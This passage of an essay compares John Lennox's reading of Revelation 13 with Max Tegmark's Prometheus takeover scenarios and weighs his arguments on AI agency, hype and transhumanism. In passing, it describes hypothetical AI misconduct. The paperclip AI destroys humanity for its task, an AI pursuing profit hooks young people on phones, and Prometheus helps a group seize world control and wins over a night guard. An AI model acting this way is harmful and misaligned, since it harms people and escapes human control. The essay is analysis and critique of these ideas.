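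Even if Lennox is right that information is immaterial, it is hard to see why this would be a problem for AGI, since ordinary computers would already be storing and processing something immaterial. If a message can pass from papyrus to a screen, it is a little easier to believe that a skill could pass from neurons to silicon. The argument would refute Tegmark's philosophy without making Prometheus any less likely.

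### The charge of hype in 2026

In *2084*, Lennox suggests that people speculate more about AI the less they have worked on it, while its builders tend to be more cautious. But builders disagree among themselves. In his TED talk, Tegmark contrasts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected AGI to take hundreds of years, with DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who was trying to build it much sooner. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's New Left Review article on *Life 3.0*, makes a fairer complaint, that Tegmark argues for superintelligence in broad terms and disregards the practical difficulties of building it.

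Since then, AI has done much of what once sounded like hype, and Lennox himself supplies some of the evidence. In The Singju Post's *God, AI and the End of History* (2026), a February 2026 interview about his book on Revelation, he said that Hassabis had used AI to solve the 50-year-old problem of how proteins fold, and had then worked out the folding of over 200 million of them. He also described a test in which an AI system and 16 top lawyers examined a complicated legal brief. The lawyers got 60% of it right and the AI got 96%. Lennox gave no source for these figures. If they are right, they count against Vervaeke's claim that machines can't pick out the points that matter, because examining a complicated brief requires that ability. (He could reply that the AI borrowed it from the lawyers whose work it learned from.) They are less of a problem for Penrose's argument that some truths are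 beyond the reach of any fixed set of rules, because a machine can do much skilled work without reaching those truths.

Machines can also win people's trust. Vervaeke told Lennox that he gets emails every day from people who believe their chatbot is sentient and wise and say they follow it. The emails can't show how common this is, but they make Prometheus's appeal to Steve, the night-shift guard, easier to believe.

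Cases like these make it harder to dismiss Tegmark's claims about capability as hype. They don't show that a machine could go from mediocre to superhuman over a weekend, as Prometheus does. They also don't help decide whether machines are conscious or whether naturalism is true, since a system could examine the same brief equally well whether or not it has an inner life and whether or not God exists.

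### Lennox's change of mind about agency

In the 2023 lecture, Lennox treated ChatGPT as narrow AI, a very advanced version of the predictive text on his first smartphone. Speaking to Vervaeke in July 2025, he made much the same comparison and said that anything near AGI was "a very long way" off. In the Singju Post interview of February 2026, however, he said that most people had regarded AI as a tool rather than an agent, but that AIs were now showing signs of agency "in a very restricted but real sense".

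A software developer's article in *The Times* had impressed Lennox. The developer described an app in plain English and left the AI to work for some hours. It wrote thousands of lines of code, tried out the buttons as a user would and fixed what didn't work. It also made decisions about how people might use the app that had never occurred to the developer. Lennox saw a danger that a system with a broad goal such as making money might find ways its designers never thought of to keep young people attached to their phones. He compared this to the old story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity because people are irrelevant to the task.

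The AI in that story is neither conscious nor malicious. By taking it seriously, Lennox comes close to Tegmark's position that the danger lies in competence, and he can no longer treat consciousness as the barrier he described in 2020. He has also become more careful about saying "never". When an interviewer asked what AI could not do, he said that things people call impossible one day turn out to be possible the next, and gave protein folding as an example.

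Lennox holds that a machine has no qualia, meaning individual experiences such as the scent of a rose or the feel of a sea breeze, and no understanding of right and wrong. He concludes that nobody can blame a machine for what it does. Any ethical rules it has come from its makers, and the blame belongs to people.

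## The Book of Revelation as Lennox's rival scenario

If people are to blame for what machines do, the future depends on human nature, which Lennox turns to the Bible to understand. He presents Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, as a rival to Tegmark's scenarios of where the world is heading, and he considers it more credible.

### What Revelation 13 describes

A Christian called John wrote Revelation for seven churches in what is now western Turkey. *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?*, a Mind Matters extract from Lennox's 2020 podcast with Marks, gives the conventional date as about AD 95, late in the cruel reign of the emperor Domitian.

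In chapter 13, a beast with seven heads and ten horns comes out of the sea. A dragon, already identified as Satan, gives it authority, and the whole world worships it. A second beast then rises from the earth, looking like a lamb but speaking like a dragon. It performs miracles and tells people to make an image of the first beast. It gives the image breath so that it can speak, and those who refuse to worship the image die. It also forces everyone to take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it. The mark is the first beast's name or the number of that name, 666.

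Lennox reads this chapter together with Daniel 7 and the apostle Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. In Daniel 7, four beasts come out of the sea, and a heavenly interpreter explains that they are kingdoms. The last one produces a boastful ruler who persecutes God's people until God's court condemns him and "one like a son of man" receives an everlasting kingdom. In his letter, Paul tells church members who thought Christ had already returned that a "man of lawlessness" must appear first. This man will sit in God's temple and proclaim himself to be God, and Christ will destroy him.

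In the February 2026 interview in The Singju Post, Lennox said that this man matches the monster of Revelation exactly (he prefers "monster" to "beast"). He relies heavily on the letter because he thinks it contains no symbolism and so can help explain the symbols elsewhere. But the letter is less plain than he suggests, because Paul elsewhere calls the church God's temple, and some Christians think he means the church here too. The passage might then describe corruption inside the church rather than a ruler of the world.

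Lennox reads symbols as standing for realities, a rule he learned from C. S. Lewis. When someone has a broken heart, he says, the sorrow is real even though the heart isn't physically defective. This is a good answer to people who ignore Revelation because it is full of monsters, but it doesn't settle which reality its writer meant. He could have meant the Roman Empire.

### How closely the chapter matches Tegmark's stories

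In the Houston lecture, Lennox called Revelation 13 "almost identical to the Prometheus project of Tegmark". He had merged two of Tegmark's stories, so the table lists them separately.

| | Revelation 13 | The opening tale | The bracelet state of chapter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | A beast, which Lennox takes to be an empire, its leader or both | The Omegas, in secret | A human tyrant |
| Source of power | Satan | Prometheus's inventions, and the money and votes they bring | Surveillance by Prometheus |
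| Deception | Miracles and a speaking image | Hidden owners and persuasive media | A pretext of fighting crime and helping in emergencies |
| Worship | Compulsory | None, though people are grateful and loyal | None; obedience is enough |
| Mark or bracelet | A mark that people need to buy and sell | Neither | A bracelet that tracks, listens and punishes |
| Penalty | Death for refusing to worship | Coups against dictators who resist | Shocks, paralysis or pain; death for removing the bracelet |

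The three accounts share some features. In each, one power controls the planet and misleads its inhabitants. In Revelation and the bracelet state, everyone must carry a sign of submission and can die for disobeying. Tegmark also describes a likeness of Steve's dead wife that resembles Revelation's speaking image, although Lennox doesn't mention this likeness in his talks.

Nobody in Tegmark's two stories has to worship anything. This is an important difference from Revelation because Lennox sees worship as the core of biblical apocalyptic writing, according to Nathan Barczi, who reviews the expanded edition in the Center for Pastor Theologians' *2084 and the AI Revolution*. Lennox finds worship instead in Harari's plan to upgrade humans into gods and in groups that already worship AI. In a passage of the 2025 book that Muehlenberg quotes, Lennox predicts that the world "will end up worshipping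 an intelligent machine".

Lennox's parallel for Revelation's control of trade also comes from outside Tegmark's story, in which the bracelet plays no part in trade. China's social credit system is a better match. Lennox told the C.S. Lewis Institute that people who break its rules may find that their credit card no longer works. His full comparison therefore draws on several modern sources, and none of them resembles Revelation as closely as he says Tegmark's story does.

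Lennox's retellings also tend to make Tegmark's scenario and Revelation more alike. In 2020 he told Mind Matters that Tegmark's bracelet would determine whether people were "socially acceptable", and in February 2026 he said that the government could use it to poison people who didn't conform to its ideology. In Tegmark's account, the poison is only for people who tamper with the bracelet. Lennox also modernizes the mark in Revelation, which he described in 2020 as "an implanted chip". Muehlenberg (2025), in *Communism, Tyranny and Our AI Future*, quotes Lennox's later remark that a radio-frequency chip "sounds suspiciously like" the mark, because people usually have such chips inserted in the right hand. In Revelation, John doesn't explain how the mark works.

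### From closing chapters to a book

The theme has grown since 2020. The first edition of *2084* has thirteen chapters, and Books At a Glance lists the last four as covering Christ, his return, Revelation and the time of the end. The Daily Declaration's *John Lennox on AI* describes the last two of the 2024 edition's seventeen chapters as being about biblical prophecy and AI. The 2025 book covers all 22 chapters of Revelation in about 600 pages.

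The book's publisher, SPCK, advertises it as a warning that AI could "deceive billions" under the direction of the Antichrist. In February 2026, Lennox described it more modestly as an exposition of Revelation "with a careful eye on technology". He said the publishers had liked the passages on technology so much that they wanted technology in the title, and that many people wrongly thought this was his latest book on AI.

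Lennox is also careful about which technology, if any, John's vision refers to. He told Marks that he was not one of the speculators who know exactly what it means. On whether the speaking image might be a partial form of AGI, he said, "We just don't know." In the 2025 book he writes that guesses based on the technology of the 1960s would look very dated now. That October he put the idea as a question in an article in *The Times*. Evangelicals Now quotes him asking of Revelation 13, "Could this be a diabolical AI system?" By the following February he said that Tegmark's bracelet state was "exactly what Revelation is talking about", though he immediately softened this to a reasonable suggestion. This caution is sensible, but it fits poorly with his remark about chips in the right hand.

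### The argument from consistency

Lennox has used the comparison to make much the same argument since 2020:

1. Serious people take Tegmark's scenario seriously.
2. Revelation describes a similar future.
3. There is better evidence for Revelation's account than for Tegmark's.
4. So these people should take Revelation more seriously than they take Tegmark.

He also gives a shorter version that omits the third step. In the 2025 book he finds it "rather odd and inconsistent" that people take Tegmark and Harari seriously but treat Revelation as fantasy like Harry Potter.

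The shorter version fails because two people can predict the same thing for different reasons. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam, and a villager has dreamed of a flood. The crack makes the villager's dream more likely to come true, but it is no reason to think that dreams reveal the future. Tegmark, like the engineer, gives reasons that other people can check. He also offers only a thought experiment, whereas Lennox takes Revelation to predict what will happen, which needs much stronger support.

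Lennox also complains that people don't ask how Revelation "turns out to be so prescient". But a prophecy is prescient only if it comes true, and Revelation's likeness to Tegmark's fictional story of the Omegas isn't evidence that it will. Real surveillance is better evidence, but the more naturally technology leads to tyranny, the less surprising it is that somebody foresaw a tyranny, particularly somebody who lived under Domitian.

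The comparison does at least weaken one objection to Revelation. Lennox told the C.S. Lewis Institute that a world leader who controlled the economy through a mark on everyone's forehead used to be inconceivable, and anybody who rejected Revelation for that reason now needs a better one. He often claims no more than this. In his interview with The Master's University, he described Tegmark's scenario as an opportunity to explain what the Bible offers by contrast, and it is a reasonable way to start that conversation.

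As an argument, however, it depends on the third step, and therefore on Lennox's separate case for Christianity, which centres on the resurrection. If God raised Jesus from the dead, Lennox reasons, then people should believe what Jesus said about himself, including his claim at his trial that he would come on the clouds of heaven. Historians and philosophers have argued over the evidence for the resurrection for centuries, and nothing in *Life 3.0* makes that evidence stronger or weaker.

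Even a reader who accepts the resurrection needs further reasons to think that Revelation 13 predicts a future world state. For example, Costi quotes the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright's judgement that the historical probability of the resurrection is "so high as to be virtually certain". But in The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), Wright urges Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility to AI while calling speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern, though he may not have been referring to Lennox, who is Irish.

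Tegmark does not seem to have replied to any of this in public.

### Other explanations for the likeness

Lennox treats technology and the Bible as independent evidence for the same future. In February 2026 he described a conversation with a world-famous technologist, whom he didn't name, who agreed that technology was heading towards a totalitarian world state and that Scripture seemed to describe something similar. Lennox concluded that the two were "flowing together". But he also mentioned the man's biblical background, which may well have shaped the man's expectations of technology.

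The same may be true of secular writing about AI in general. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that popular authors such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had taken over the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people leave a corrupt world and mortal bodies for a perfect world and better bodies. His book shows that a likeness between the Bible and a modern scenario can come from borrowing rather than from coincidence or fulfilled prophecy. But it is mostly about hopes of heaven and came out seven years before *Life 3.0*, so it can't show that Tegmark took his bracelet from Revelation.

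Lennox says something close to this himself in the first edition of *2084*, where he writes that the *Homo deus* project "could be seen as a parody" of Christian teaching (quoted in Luckraft's review). Barczi likewise praises him for showing that technology has its own "gospel" story. But if secular writers have imitated Christianity, their agreement with the Bible adds little to its credibility, because they didn't reach their ideas independently.

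Tegmark may also have needed no model. Anyone who imagines a complete tyranny has to work out how the ruler will identify people, keep them dependent and punish them. For these details, John of Patmos could draw on the Roman Empire and Tegmark on existing technology such as the Apple Watch.

### Was John writing about his own time?

Many Christian scholars think that John was mainly describing the Roman world. In Psephizo's *Robotics, technology, and reading Revelation 13*, the New Testament scholar Ian Paul applies this view to the speaking image. He suggests that John was describing technology that people of his day knew, and that two other readings are wrong. He says that academic commentators often dismiss the image as exaggeration, while futurists, who take much of Revelation to predict events still to come, see it as part of the end times.

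Ancient engineers built moving statues for religious display. The Greek writer Athenaeus described a seated figure eight cubits high, or about 3.6 metres, that rose from its seat in a procession, poured out milk and sat down again without anyone touching it. Researchers have since shown how a mechanism of the period could have done this. The emperor Caligula had a device that made peals of thunder in response to real ones. Ephesus, one of the cities John wrote to, had a colossal statue of an emperor, either Domitian or his brother Titus. Ian Paul thinks John was showing how emperor worship used spectacle to win people's submission.

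Ian Paul's evidence about statues weakens one of Lennox's reasons for looking to modern technology, that Revelation contains things that were not readily conceivable before. If John's readers knew of statues that seemed to be alive, John didn't have to foresee AI to write about one. But Lennox's main example is control of the world's economy, and Paul's evidence doesn't apply to that.

In a blog post that he tagged with Lennox's name, the Reformed theologian Kim Riddlebarger objects instead to the recent habit of linking the Antichrist with new technology. He points out that the word "antichrist" never appears in Revelation. It comes from the letters of John, where it refers to people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. This is a better objection to SPCK's advertising than to Lennox's argument, since Lennox usually speaks of the monster or the man of lawlessness and acknowledges that the New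 Testament mentions many antichrists. But it is a reminder that readers have assembled the single villain of popular prophecy from several texts.

When an interviewer asked Lennox in February 2026 whether Revelation was about the first century, the future or recurring patterns, he said it was about all of them. Christians who died for refusing to worship Caesar were really facing the monster, he said, but history is leading up to a final one. In his view, prophecies often have an immediate fulfilment and a more distant one. He also borrows an argument from a late friend, a Cambridge chemist, that if biblical prophecy is genuine prediction and Christ has not yet returned, Revelation must apply at least partly to the present. That doesn't quite follow, because the final events could still be many centuries away.

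Reading Revelation on several levels is an old and respectable practice, but it makes the prediction very hard to test. Any tyranny can count as an early fulfilment, and after it falls, readers can still expect the final one. Lennox's warnings about surveillance don't depend on the prediction. Ian Paul rejects the futurist reading, yet ends by asking where systems of domination now use technology to impress people and compromise their allegiance to Christ. Lennox asks much the same question about China and Silicon Valley.

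### Christ as the true *Homo deus*

In Revelation, Christ returns, the monster loses, and a new heaven and earth begin, so Lennox says the "end of history" in his title means only the end of history as we know it. He told The Master's University that Harari's phrase *Homo deus*, "the man who is God", properly belongs to Christ, whom he sees as God who became human. In Houston he also applied it to the man of lawlessness, whom he sees as a human who claims to be God, adding the words "homo Deus" as he read out Paul's letter.

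Harari expects this century to bring a serious attempt to overcome death, which he regards as a technical problem. Lennox tells people who share this hope that they are "too late", because God solved the problem when he raised Christ. He says that people who trust Christ receive a new life now and that God will later raise their bodies too, which he calls the biggest "upload" he has ever read of. Tripp Parker, a Christian who works in applied AI, argues in his review of Lennox's book for the organisation AI and Faith that fighting death ought to be part of Christians' work, since they believe it came into the world through sin. He would have liked the book to say more about how AI could help. Lennox approves of medical AI, but he needs to explain where healing ends and the futile attempt to overcome death begins.

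Lennox objects that technological utopias ignore sin, by which he means a rebellion against God that damages everything people build. In Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, he said the transhumanist programme was "doomed to failure" because it had no solution to sin. His historical examples are the Soviet "new man" and the Nazi attempt to breed a superior race. An audience member in Houston had friends who assumed that smarter people would make good decisions. When this person asked for the odds that transhumanism could overcome sinful decision-makers, Lennox answered, "Zero."

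Part of this argument does not depend on theology. Costi mentions the philosopher David Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks moral rules when he benefits and wants everyone else to keep them. Greater intelligence would only make such a person better at this. The Omegas trust their own good intentions, but Prometheus does not guarantee that those intentions will last. Tegmark makes a similar point when he imagines power corrupting their chief executive.

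But more modest safeguards are still worth having, even though utopias fail. Competition law and a free press exist because people often aren't good. Lennox seems to agree. He told the Houston audience that he wanted the best people in the world to write rules for AI, although he thinks rules are not enough without a change of heart.

The last part of his answer concerns human worth. In a passage of the 2024 edition that The Daily Declaration quotes, Lennox writes that humans are unique "precisely because God could and did become one". Barczi thinks the book could have said more about what being human means. Lennox often criticises people who claim that AI handles information better than humans do, and Barczi asks what would follow if further progress closed the gap. The passage about God becoming human suggests an answer for Christians, since human worth that rests on what God did doesn't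 depend on being better than machines at anything.
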